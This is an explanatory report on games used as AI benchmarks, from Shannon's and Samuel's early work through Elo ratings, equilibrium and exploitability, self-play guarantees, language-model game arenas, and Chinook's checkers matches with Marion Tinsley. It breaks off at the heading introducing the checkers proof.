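# Benchmark games for strategic AI, from checkers and Go to Diplomacy: what each tests and what the results show

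## What a benchmark game is and the terms needed to read the results

A benchmark game is one that researchers use to measure and compare the ability of AI systems. Examples include chess, checkers, Go, backgammon, poker, the board game Stratego, the video game StarCraft II, and Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate over a map of Europe. Researchers began designing game-playing programs around 1950, and for decades most programs played only one game. More recently, researchers have also tested language models, which are general-purpose systems that learn mainly from text. These models play by reading a description of the position and writing a move.

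The results include proofs about a game, matches against champions, and rankings of programs against one another. Reading them requires a few terms, mostly from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide.

### Why researchers chose games

Before any computer could play chess, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) explained how a general-purpose computer might do so and why the problem was worth studying. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, granted that chess was perhaps of no practical importance, but he hoped that work on it would help solve harder problems of the same kind, such as translating languages or making strategic decisions in simplified military operations. These problems involve symbols more than numbers, require something like judgement, and have solutions that range from good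 to bad instead of being simply right or wrong.

Shannon chose chess as a starting point because its rules define both the legal moves and the goal, it is hard but not hopeless, and its board of squares and pieces is easy to represent digitally. He also argued that, because people generally believe good chess requires thinking, a machine that played well would force them either to accept mechanised thinking or to narrow what they mean by "thinking". This fourth reason is a claim about what success would prove, and it is much easier to dispute than the other three.

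Arthur Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, wanted to study learning, which Shannon's design left out. Samuel preferred checkers to chess because its simpler rules left more room for the learning methods. He also listed what a game must offer for such work:

- No known procedure guarantees a win or a draw. (Checkers later lost this property, when the makers of the program Chinook solved it.)
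- The game has a definite goal, and at least one intermediate measure, here the count of pieces, that points towards it.
- The rules are definite and known.
- People already know enough about the game to judge the program's progress.
- Many people play it, so that they can follow what the program does and compete against it.

Samuel remarked that many problems of economic importance do not meet the condition about rules. The rules that make a game convenient to study therefore also make it unlike much of what people want machines to do.

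Chess also had advantages that owed little to its rules. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, a history of computer chess, Ensmenger (2011) points to the culture around the game. Players used a standard notation, so programmers had a large store of recorded games, openings and endgame puzzles for testing their programs. Correspondence chess had accustomed people to playing opponents they never saw. Tournaments and numerical ratings let programmers show that their programs were improving year after year, which few other branches of AI could do at the time.

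Researchers came to defend this work usually by comparing it with biology. In 1965, by Ensmenger's account, the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify using expensive computer time for chess at a physics institute in Moscow. He answered that chess was the drosophila of artificial intelligence, referring to the fruit fly on which geneticists did much of their early work. John McCarthy (1989), in *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, also credited Kronrod with the phrase, but placed it in 1966, during a telegraph match between Moscow and Stanford, McCarthy's university. McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, explained the reasoning by imagining that someone reproached the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan for not studying elephants, which are far more useful than fruit flies. Morgan could have replied that fruit flies produce a new generation in two weeks or less, that thousands fit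 in a bottle, and that they are cheap to feed. Games can likewise be played quickly, cheaply and in large numbers, though McCarthy was already complaining that computer chess had not lived up to the comparison.

Easy repetition matters even more in games that involve luck. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which language models play one another, including a poker tournament among ten models that ran to 900,000 hands. The organisers dealt every sequence of cards twice, with the players' seats swapped, so that neither model could win only because it was dealt better cards.

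The same paper gives a newer reason for using games. Models now score so high on many fixed sets of test questions that the scores no longer distinguish them, and the answers may have leaked into the training data. Human judges, the common alternative, apply inconsistent standards. A game needs no judge, and it becomes harder as the opponents improve.

### Search and self-play

Search means computing the consequences of possible moves before choosing one, as a chess player does when checking whether the opponent can recapture. Shannon illustrated it with a position in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The program scores the nine resulting positions, with higher numbers better for White. Black will pick the reply with the lowest score, which makes White's three moves worth +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. Programmers call this procedure minimax because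 it alternates between one side's maximum and the other side's minimum.

The scores are estimates. In Shannon's sample formula, a queen is worth 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small adjustments for factors like weak pawns and freedom of movement. A program that could search to the end of the game would not need estimates, but chess has too many possible games for that. A typical position allows about 30 moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10^120. A program that checked a million lines of play per second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

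Self-play is training in which a system learns by playing against copies of itself. Samuel's checkers program did this with two players, called Alpha and Beta. Both searched a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted formula. Alpha revised its formula during play. When looking further ahead gave a position a different score from the one Alpha had first assigned, it adjusted the weights to reduce the error. Beta kept its formula fixed for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost repeatedly, usually three times, the program changed Alpha's formula drastically, in case small adjustments could no longer improve it.

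In a first series of 28 games, play improved from extremely poor to nearly the level of what Samuel called "a better-than-average player". Yet Alpha lost five of the last seven games. Beta had been inheriting Alpha's improvements, so the score between them showed only which copy was ahead at the moment. Samuel had to use human opponents and published games to find out how good either one was. He estimated that the program needed 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better than the person who wrote it. That was a modest standard. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reported in 1967 that, even after large improvements, the program still could not outplay checkers masters.

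Self-play has a different weakness in cooperative games. In the card game Hanabi, where partners share one score, two copies of a system can develop conventions that no other partner understands. Researchers check for this with cross-play, which pairs agents trained separately.

### What players know and what they want

A game has perfect information when every player sees the whole state of the game, as in chess. It has hidden information, which the literature often calls "imperfect information", when some players know things that others do not, as in poker, where each player holds private cards. Chance is a separate property. Robbins's *The Games AIs Play*, a review that sorts fifteen games by their features, classes backgammon as a game of chance with perfect information, since both players see the board and the dice. Stratego involves no chance during play but has hidden information,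 because each player conceals the identity of their pieces.

In a two-player game like chess, with perfect information and no chance, every position has a definite value: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each can force at least a draw. Shannon imagined two players of unlimited intellect who draw colours and look at the pieces for a moment, after which one of them resigns or they agree to a draw. Nobody has yet computed which of the three values the starting position in chess has.

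Games also differ in how far the players' interests conflict. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. In two-player poker, for example, every chip a player wins comes from the opponent. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Two neighbours in Diplomacy both benefit from an alliance against a third, although each would like to control the whole board.

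### Equilibrium and exploitability in rock-paper-scissors

A strategy is a rule for choosing a move in any situation. A pure strategy always makes the same choice in the same situation, while a mixed strategy chooses at random with set probabilities. Being predictable can put a player at a disadvantage when players hide cards or move at the same time, but in principle it does no harm when the opponent can see everything. Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest familiar game that shows how large the disadvantage can be.

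Let a win count 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Suppose that one player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who knows these habits can work out the average gain per round from each reply:

| Reply | Wins | Losses | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0.25 (against scissors) | 0.25 (against paper) | 0 |
| Always paper | 0.50 (against rock) | 0.25 (against scissors) | 0.25 |
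| Always scissors | 0.25 (against paper) | 0.50 (against rock) | −0.25 |

Paper is the best reply, and it earns a quarter of a point per round.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time. Every reply to such a player averages 0, so neither gains by switching. Exploitability is how much worse a strategy does on average than equilibrium play when each faces the opponent best suited to beat it. In this game, equilibrium play averages 0 and the player who favours rock loses 0.25, so favouring rock has an exploitability of 0.25.

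A strategy that is hard to exploit doesn't necessarily win the most. Someone who always plays paper wins an average of 0.25 points a round against the player who favours rock, but loses a full point every round to anyone who notices and switches to scissors. The equilibrium player breaks even on average against both. A strategy with no exploitability can therefore finish below an easily exploited one in a tournament full of weak players. *Game Arena* prompts its poker models to play close to equilibrium by default and to depart from it only to take advantage of an opponent's habits.

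Researchers often cannot compute exploitability exactly in a very large game, and an opponent who beats the strategy gives only a lower bound on it. Equilibrium play is guaranteed to be safe only in two-player zero-sum games. With three or more players, someone who follows an equilibrium strategy can still lose if the others do not follow theirs.

### Elo ratings

Most rankings of players use some form of the Elo rating, a number for playing strength. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the system for chess, and the US Chess Federation had adopted it by the 1960s. The gap between two ratings predicts the expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw a half and a loss 0. If D is the first player's rating minus the second's, then the first player's expected score E is

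E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a lead of 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316. Dividing 1 by 1.316 gives 0.76, so the stronger player should score about 76%. That could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or 52 wins and 48 draws. Players with equal ratings should each score 50%, and a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91%.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which rates 39 language models at chess in the Game Arena, puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,648 and its Gemini 3.8 Flash at 1,459. By the formula, Carbon should score about 75% against 3.8 Flash. Only the difference between ratings is meaningful, because the formula uses nothing else. The Game Arena sets its lowest-rated model to 0, so a model's rating can differ between pools. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for example, was rated 1,297 among eleven models and 1,215 among the 39. Neither rating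 can be compared with a human club player's.

In this report, "superhuman" means stronger than the best human players under the stated match conditions. A rating among programs cannot by itself show that one of them is superhuman. That requires games against people, or against programs whose strength relative to people is already known.

### Specialised systems and language models

A specialised system is a program built or trained for one game or family of games, such as the chess engine Stockfish. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which announced the Game Arena in August 2025, acknowledged that such engines would without a doubt beat every leading language model. Specialised systems and language models face different tests even when they play the same game. A specialised chess program has the rules built in. Shannon called merely legal chess trivial, since a short routine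 can list the permitted moves, and everything of interest lay in choosing among them. A result for such a program is therefore evidence about its search and learning methods and the computing power behind them.

A language model has no such routine. It depends on a harness, the software that shows it the game state and turns its answer into a move. The *Game Arena* harness for chess provides the position and the moves so far as text, but doesn't list the legal moves. A model that gives four unacceptable answers in a row loses the game. The strongest models needed a retry less than once in five games. The weakest, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, needed more than five retries in a single game and often more than ten. Their defeats therefore reflect trouble keeping track of the board as well as poor strategy, and a harness that listed the legal moves would have measured a different mix of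 skills.

Memorisation also makes the results harder to interpret. Only about 10 to 20% of the retries in error-filled games came early in the game, which Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute partly to memorised openings. When no opening was set, the models all favoured the Sicilian Defence. The ranking barely changed when the organisers started games from twenty popular openings, so a few familiar first moves do not explain who wins.

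*GENSTRAT* (2026) looked for the same effect in poker. It ranks language models across a range of games and measures how closely each game resembles Kuhn and Leduc poker, two miniature versions common in research. If models won by recognising poker, the higher-ranked models should have had their largest advantage in the games most like it. After adjustment for the games' other properties, resemblance to poker did not predict that advantage. Without the adjustment, the leading models did better the further a game was from poker. This is good evidence against simple recognition as the explanation in games of this kind. Recognition is harder to rule out in chess, because far more chess theory is in print.

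## What the rules of each game test

The rules of a game determine which abilities can affect the result, and therefore what the game tests as a benchmark. Being a good liar doesn't help a chess player, and a Hanabi player who plans far ahead can still play the wrong card after misreading a partner's hint.

*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), a survey of proposed intelligence tests, describes early criteria from Masum and colleagues, who wanted tasks that measure important abilities, allow different kinds of strategies, give reproducible results and stay relevant for a long time. The survey describes the proposal as incomplete because nobody had worked out which tasks met these criteria or how to measure the tasks' breadth and importance.

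In a strategy game used as a benchmark, skill should outweigh luck, and there should be many levels of strength between a beginner and the best players. Memorised play should not be enough to win, and success should require some model of what the other players will do. The score should also measure the ability that people claim it measures. No game has all of these properties in full, but organisers can improve some of them by changing how they run the matches.

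### Luck and levels of skill

One common measure of a game's depth is the longest chain of players in which each beats the next, say, 60% of the time. The forum post *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* shows what is wrong with this by inventing two variants of chess. In deca-chess, the players play ten games and whoever wins more of them wins the match. In coin-chess, they toss a three-sided coin: one side gives the win to the first player, another gives it to the second, and the third means that they play a game of chess. Both variants involve exactly the knowledge that chess does. But suppose that the stronger player wins 60% of ordinary games and that no single game is drawn:

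| Variant | Stronger player's expected score | Elo gap that this score implies |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 60% | 70 points |
| Deca-chess | 73% | 176 points |
| Coin-chess | 53% | 23 points |

The same difference in skill looks more than seven times as large in one variant as in another. A wider spread of ratings in one game than in another therefore doesn't show that the first game has more to learn. Such comparisons most understate how much there is to learn in poker, because luck dominates any single hand.

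Longer matches reduce the effect of luck, but they cost more. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* limits each pair of language models to 40 games in chess and 200 matches of 100 hands each in poker, and poker accounts for 72.5% of the project's spending on models. Randomised play has a similar effect to luck. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) tested a Stratego program over 20 games against one champion, partly because strong Stratego players randomise so much that competent opponents beat them more often than in chess.

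Having many levels isn't enough either, because the levels have to come from something players can learn. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that comparing heights might be the deepest game by such measures, with about seven billion levels. *Modern Techniques for Ancient Games* (2021) describes strategic depth in terms of the number and complexity of the strategies available to learn. It also lists flaws that researchers can detect by having programs play against themselves, which are that a game is too short or too long, favours one side, or ends in too many draws. Frequent draws are a particular problem for a benchmark because they make it hard to tell two strong players apart.

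Stephenson, Perez-Liebana and colleagues (2019), in *Game Complexity vs Strategic Depth*, doubt that anyone can measure a game's depth without specifying who is playing. One player may be good at long-term planning, another at judging probabilities, and a third at bluffing, and each would find different games deep. They suggest running many kinds of agent on a common set of games to see whether the measures of depth agree.

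### Memorised play, other players and the meaning of a score

*GameBench* (2024) tried to prevent language models from relying on memorised play by choosing games without published strategy guides or online strategy forums. Its nine games include Hive, Santorini and Codenames. Choosing games this way lowers the risk but can't remove it, since people also discuss less famous games elsewhere.

*GENSTRAT* generates new card games from a random seed. One uses eight cards, from ten to king in two suits, and gives each player three. Between the betting rounds, a player may look at one of the opponent's cards but has a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. When the players compare hands, a pair of jacks adds three points and every king subtracts three. No one has published an opening theory for this game. A model can still apply general knowledge of bluffing or probability, and the designers hope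 to measure that ability.

Predicting other players matters most when nobody can see the others' moves in time to respond. In Diplomacy, all players write their orders secretly and then reveal them together. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues give an example in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*. France orders a unit from Paris to Burgundy. If Germany has ordered a unit from Munich to the same province, the two block each other, because all units have equal strength. France can prevent this by having its unit in Marseille support the move, which makes it two against one. But if Italy attacks Marseille from Piedmont, the support fails and the unit from Paris is blocked again. Whether France's order was good therefore depends on what Germany and Italy ordered.

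The format of a match can prevent a game from testing a skill its rules reward, such as reasoning about the opponent. In one *GENSTRAT* experiment, three models played against fixed strategies written as computer programs. Describing the program's strategy to the model raised its result by an average of 0.72 chips per game. In the main tournament, however, each match was a single deal and the models had no memory of earlier ones, so they had almost no information about their opponents. Models that reasoned more about their opponents did not win more in the games where the opponent mattered most. A series of deals against the same opponent would test that reasoning better.

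A score may also measure something narrower than its name suggests. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* includes two team games, Word Association and Coin Game, in which copies of one model fill both seats on a team. The results show how well a model coordinates with itself, which could be quite different from how well it works with an unfamiliar partner. In Diplomacy, a player can win through good tactics, good negotiation or both, so a win alone doesn't show which skill produced it. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds six measures of negotiation, such as how often other players accepted a model's proposals, and uses another language model to label the messages.

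### Twelve benchmark games compared

The table describes the versions of these games that AI researchers usually study. "None" under communication means players can signal only through their moves.

| Game | Players | Information | Chance | Payoffs | Communication | What it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 2 | Perfect | None | Zero-sum | None | Looking ahead, forced captures | Hidden information, chance, cooperation |
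| Backgammon | 2 | Perfect | Dice | Zero-sum | None | Weighing risks and probabilities | Hidden information, cooperation |
| Chess | 2 | Perfect | None | Zero-sum | None | Long plans, exact tactics | Hidden information, chance, cooperation |
| Go | 2 | Perfect | None | Zero-sum | None | Judging territory across a large board | Hidden information, chance, cooperation |
| Poker | 2 or more | Private cards | Shuffled deck | Zero-sum | Bets only | Inferring hidden cards, bluffing, randomising | Alliances, which the rules forbid |
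| Stratego | 2 | Hidden piece types | None | Zero-sum | None | Deduction, memory and bluffing over a long game | Cooperation |
| StarCraft II | Usually 2 | Unscouted parts of the map are hidden | Very little | Zero-sum | None in duels | Scouting, managing an economy, controlling an army | Cooperation, strategy separate from speed |
| Dota 2 | 10, in two teams | Unscouted parts of the map are hidden | Some | Shared within a team, opposed between teams | Chat and map signals within a team | Teamwork and long plans in real time | Changing alliances, strategy separate from speed |
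| Hanabi | 2 to 5 | Players see every hand except their own | Shuffled deck | Fully shared | A limited supply of hints | Working out why a partner gave a hint | Conflict, free conversation |
| Overcooked | Usually 2 | Perfect | Little or none | Fully shared | None | Dividing work, keeping out of a partner's way | Conflict, hidden information |
| Diplomacy | 7 | Visible board, secret orders | None | Mixed-motive | Private messages, or none in no-press | Alliances, predicting orders, persuasion | Chance, fixed teams |
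| Werewolf | Usually 7 or more | Secret roles | Random roles | Two opposed teams | Open discussion and votes | Deceiving others and detecting deception | Long calculation, spatial planning |

A win in either of the two real-time video games is weaker evidence of good strategy than a win in a turn-based game. A StarCraft II player, for example, can win with an ordinary plan by giving orders faster and more precisely than the opponent.

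Every game leaves something out, and one response is to stop picking games by hand. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) proposed drawing them at random from all the games that a formal description language can express. It argued that the many trivial or impossible games would hardly bias a comparison, because all agents would solve the trivial ones and fail the impossible ones. It conceded that the choice of language still matters, since some languages produce more games that separate strong agents from weak ones. *GENSTRAT* does something similar within one family of games, and its generator accepted 2,000 of 12,351 seeds.

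### Why size is a poor guide to difficulty

Descriptions of game-playing AI often treat the number of possible positions as a measure of difficulty. Anthony and colleagues put the number for chess at 10^47. Go has around 10^170 positions, and a typical turn offers about 250 moves, several times as many as in chess. Diplomacy has an estimated 10^900 possible games and between 10^21 and 10^64 combinations of orders per turn, far more than the number of moves available in a turn of Go.

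A very large game can still be easy. In *Depth and Design*, the game designer Koster says Go is both deep and enormous, "but enormity doesn't imply depth". Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three matchsticks from a heap of 10^33, and whoever takes the last one wins. The game has more than 10^33 positions, but a child can play it perfectly by always leaving a multiple of four. Because 10^33 is a multiple of four, the second player can always win.

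Solving a game means computing its result under perfect play. Van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) reviewed solved two-player games with perfect information and concluded that decision complexity mattered more than the number of positions for solving a game. Decision complexity is the size of the smallest tree of moves that proves the result. If one strong reply refutes a whole class of openings, a proof can ignore most of the positions that those openings lead to.

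Hidden information adds a difficulty that these counts don't measure. A Texas hold'em player receives two cards from a deck of 52, which gives 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 possible hands. A program can easily keep a probability for each hand and update them all after every bet. A Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and there are more than 10^33 ways to do this, treating identical pieces as interchangeable. Listing them all at a billion per second would take about 3 × 10^16 years.

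In games with hidden information, a position doesn't have a value of its own. A chess program can score the positions that its moves lead to and choose the best. In poker, the value of calling a large bet depends on how often the opponent would have made the same bet with a weak hand, and therefore on hands that the opponent does not hold. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* deals with this by letting the opponent choose among several strategies at the point where the search stops. Each strategy gives the remaining positions different values, and the program has to find a plan that works well against all of the strategies.

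Rock-paper-scissors shows the same problem on a small scale. A program that searches one move ahead, assuming the opponent chooses each reply a third of the time, values rock, paper and scissors all at 0. The search therefore gives it no reason to avoid always playing rock, but an opponent who was free to change their replies would then win every round by playing paper.

According to Sokota and colleagues, the most successful earlier methods for hidden information need more computation as the amount of that information grows, which is why they worked in hold'em and failed in Stratego. Their program trains a network to guess which arrangements of the opponent's pieces are likely, then samples from those guesses. It defeated the most decorated human player after training that cost a few thousand dollars, so the number of possible arrangements, 10^33, is not by itself a measure of difficulty.

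*GENSTRAT* offers some measured evidence on what size contributes. It describes each generated game by five properties:

- the number of distinct situations that a player can face
- how far the best action now depends on later play and unseen cards
- how far it depends on who the opponent is
- how much a player gains from planning around their own cards
- how much a small departure from the best action costs

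The gap between the top models and the weakest was 1.73 chips per game wider in the largest third of games than in the smallest third. It grew slightly more, by 1.89 chips, with the dependence on later play, and it shrank as the opponent's identity became more important. Size does seem to matter, but it is correlated with three of the other properties, so it is hard to say how much of the effect is due to size itself. A game's size also can't be judged by its equipment, since the game with eight cards has more situations than about four fifths of the benchmark.

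### What equilibrium guarantees in two-player zero-sum games

Game theory offers a more useful way to divide the twelve games. Suppose that two players in a zero-sum game follow equilibrium strategies that give the first player an average payoff of *v*. By the definition of equilibrium, the second player cannot gain by switching to another strategy. Since one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, no switch can push the first player's average below *v*. The first player's strategy therefore earns at least *v* on average against any opponent, and an agent that reaches equilibrium by playing itself needs no information about its future opponents to get this guarantee. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, cite this result as the reason self-play works so well in such games.

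However, only some forms of self-play reach equilibrium. The most obvious form, repeatedly learning the best reply to the opponent's latest strategy, can cycle without reaching it. In rock-paper-scissors, the learner moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each new version beats the previous one but is just as exploitable.

Whether self-play converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information depends on the learning procedure. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that it provably converges in these games and can cycle in others, such as poker. But *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives a counterexample with perfect information, in which each player keeps finding a best reply to the other's last strategy and the process never settles. When this procedure does settle, the result is an equilibrium.

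Hidden information doesn't remove the guarantee in two-player poker or Stratego either, but it does make the simplest procedures fail. One remedy is fictitious play, in which each learner responds to the opponent's average play so far. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies then approach an equilibrium. Another is to minimise regret, the difference between what a learner earned and what it would have earned by sticking to the best single alternative. A third, which Sokota and colleagues use for Stratego, is to limit how far the strategy can move in each update, and to reduce both the update size and the strength of a stabilising penalty as training continues.

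In large games, neural networks only approximate these procedures. The theory shows that a strategy safe against every opponent exists and that self-play can move towards it, but not that a particular trained program has reached it.

### Where the guarantee fails

With a partner, the argument breaks down at the step from "the other player cannot gain" to "I cannot lose". Someone who switches strategy may hurt both players. MacQueen and Wright illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose *a* or *b*, and both score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't:

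| | Partner plays *a* | Partner plays *b* |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays *a*** | 1 each | 0 each |
| **Agent plays *b*** | 0 each | 1 each |

Suppose one agent trains against copies of itself and happens to settle on *a*. It scores a perfect 1 in training, and neither copy could do better by changing. A second agent, trained the same way, happens to settle on *b* and also scores 1. When the two agents play together, they score 0. Each has learned an equilibrium strategy, and nothing in either training run could have revealed that they would fail together.

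If each run is equally likely to end in *a* or *b*, two separately trained agents will match half the time and average 0.5. With ten equally good conventions instead of two, they would average 0.1, while their training scores would still be perfect. An agent that chooses *a* or *b* at random averages 0.5 with any partner, which is the best guarantee available but only half of what two players with a shared convention receive. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give the same payoff, and a strategy from one equilibrium played against a strategy from another gives that payoff too.

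Hanabi players have many choices between conventions that could work equally well. They might agree, for example, that a hint about a red card means "play your newest card". Cross-play experiments measure how much scores fall when agents' conventions differ.

Adding a third player complicates a game even when the payoffs still sum to zero. In another of MacQueen and Wright's examples, one player can relax or defend, and each of two attackers can attack either that player or the other attacker. Suppose a successful attack takes one point from its victim. If the attackers attack each other, their attacks cancel. If one attacks the first player while the other attacks its rival, the rival loses a point to the other attacker.

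If the first player relaxes while the attackers fight each other, all three score 0. This is a Nash equilibrium because no player gains by changing strategy alone. An attacker who turned on the relaxed player would win a point from that player but lose one to the other attacker. If both attackers turn on the relaxed player, however, each gains a point and the relaxed player loses two. The relaxed player could have guaranteed a score of 0 by defending, but had no incentive to do so in the equilibrium.

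*Securing Equal Share* (2024) found similar failures when it ran several self-play methods on two small symmetric zero-sum games for more than two players. A fair share in these games is a payoff of 0, and none of the methods could consistently secure it in the worst case. One game has several equilibria. The starting point influenced which one the learners reached, and some were bad choices against the opponents they then faced. The other game has only one equilibrium, and all the methods settled on it, but playing it still did not guarantee a fair share.

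Programs based on self-play have beaten professionals at poker with several players, even though the theoretical guarantee doesn't cover such games. To explain this, MacQueen and Wright suggest that some multiplayer games are close to a collection of separate two-player contests, and that strategies remain safe if an equilibrium of the whole game is also nearly an equilibrium of each contest. Their experiments on a small poker game indicate that self-play ends up in a part of the game with roughly this structure. Anthony and colleagues give a more practical reason, which is that poker players often fold until only two remain and the rules prohibit collusion. In Diplomacy, two-player situations are rare and alliances are essential. An agent trained by self-play has done well there against its own copies but badly against humanlike players.

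The guarantee therefore covers checkers, backgammon, chess, Go, Stratego, two-player poker and StarCraft II duels. If a program is close to equilibrium, a good result in these games can be evidence of strength against opponents in general. The guarantee covers Dota 2 only if one system controls a whole team, because an agent that joins unfamiliar teammates faces the coordination problem again. In Hanabi, Overcooked, Diplomacy and Werewolf, a score always depends partly on who else was playing, so it means little unless the other players are identified.

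### How researchers rated the demands of ten games

For *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, fifteen AI research scientists rated ten games on six demands, skipping any games they didn't know. They were volunteers who study games or play them enthusiastically, and none was an author of the paper. A score of 0 meant that the demand was absent, and 5 meant that it defined the game. For planning, a 5 meant that the outcome depends on who searches deeper and plans further ahead.

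The last column below gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

| Game | Raters | Planning | Tactics | Spatial reasoning | Beliefs under uncertainty | Social reasoning | Language | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 15 | 4.93 | 4.13 | 3.87 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
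| Checkers | 15 | 4.40 | 3.53 | 3.47 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Four in a Row | 14 | 4.50 | 3.79 | 3.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Dots and Boxes | 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Lines of Action | 3 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Dark Hex | 4 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 3.50 | 3.25 | 1.75 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Coin Game | 3 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
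| Poker (two players) | 15 | 2.93 | 2.73 | 0.80 | 4.93 | 4.07 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Bargaining | 7 | 2.14 | 2.00 | 0.29 | 4.14 | 4.14 | 1.14 | 0.70 |
| Word Association | 9 | 1.22 | 1.56 | 0.44 | 3.11 | 3.89 | 4.56 | 0.67 |

Chess and poker test very different abilities. Chess scored 4.93 for planning and 0.47 for reasoning about uncertain beliefs, while poker scored 2.93 and 4.93. Doing well in one is therefore little evidence that a model has the ability most important in the other. Results from the same paper are consistent with this. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly equal overall ratings, but Opus did better in most of the board games and Sol did better in poker and bargaining.

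Overall agreement was 0.745, which is respectable for judgements of this kind. Some of it required no expertise, since anyone can see that chess involves almost no language. The raters also didn't always follow the scale. A 0 for beliefs was supposed to mean that both players observe everything, as they do in chess and Lines of Action, but these games received 0.47 and 1.00. The ratings describe the kind of demand a game makes and are little guide to its difficulty. Four in a Row scored slightly higher than checkers for planning, although researchers solved Four in a Row almost two decades before checkers.

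The five board games with perfect information all score high on planning, tactics and spatial reasoning, so their results can't show which of the three a model is good at. Poker and Bargaining likewise combine beliefs and social reasoning. Dark Hex, in which players try to connect two sides of a board without seeing the opponent's stones, and Coin Game are the two that mix planning with uncertainty about hidden facts. Their scores would be the most useful but are the least reliable, because they had only four and three raters, respectively, and the lowest agreement between raters.

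The survey did not include Go, Hanabi, Diplomacy or Stratego, which combines the same demands on a far larger scale. Of the twelve games compared earlier, the raters scored only checkers, chess and poker.

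## Games solved by computation: checkers and limit poker

In 1963, Arthur Samuel's checkers program won a single game in a match against a capable human player. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) recounts how people exaggerated the result over the years until some claimed that checkers was "solved". The paper also reports the actual solution, which came 44 years after Samuel's win. That win showed only that his program did better than one opponent in the positions that arose, while a proof has to deal with every legal move that any opponent could make, including opponents stronger than anyone now playing.

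Researchers distinguish three levels of solution, following the computer scientist Victor Allis:

- An ultra-weak solution gives the result of perfect play from the starting position, but not necessarily a way to achieve it. In the board game Hex, the first player can always win, but on large boards nobody knows how.
- A weak solution adds a strategy that secures this result from the start of the game.
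- A strong solution gives the result, and a way to achieve it, from every legal position. Awari, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, has one.

Allis also required that the strategy run on reasonable computing resources. Without that condition, Shannon's minimax procedure would count as a solution to chess, even though no computer could run it to the end of the game.

### Chinook's matches with Marion Tinsley

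Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began work on the checkers program Chinook in 1989 to challenge the world champion, Marion Tinsley. Tinsley, a mathematics teacher, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, by Schaeffer and colleagues' count. Chinook earned a title match by finishing second to Tinsley in the 1990 US championship. The American and English federations refused to let a computer play for a human title, so Tinsley resigned the title and agreed to play Chinook anyway. The federations then created a separate man-machine championship.

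The match was in London in August 1992. Tinsley won four games and Chinook two, with 33 draws, according to the University of Alberta's *1992 Man vs. Machine World Championship*. For the rematch, Schaeffer's group gave Chinook a faster computer, a much larger collection of opening moves, and exact results for 148 billion endgame positions. Tinsley said playing Chinook was "like playing a library," according to Deseret News' *champion vs machine in checkers*.

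The rematch began in Boston in August 1994. Tinsley withdrew because of ill health after six draws, and Chinook became champion by forfeit. Doctors diagnosed him with cancer the following week, and he died in April 1995. Chinook was the first program to win a human world championship in any game, but in *World Checkers Champion*, Schaeffer (2019) called the victory "bittersweet".

Six draws are very weak evidence of who was stronger. In 1992, 33 of the 39 games were draws, and at that rate six in a row would happen about 37% of the time, even if neither side had improved. Chinook's other results were better evidence. In 1994 and 1995 it lost one of 196 games against masters, grandmasters and commercial programs, and by 1996 Schaeffer's group considered it much stronger than any living player.

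None of these games could settle the comparison with Tinsley, but Schaeffer and colleagues hoped that a proof would. If checkers is a draw with perfect play, a perfect program never loses, whereas even Tinsley occasionally did. That argument applies to the program that came out of the proof, but it doesn't show that the 1994 version was better than Tinsley.

### How the checkers proof works

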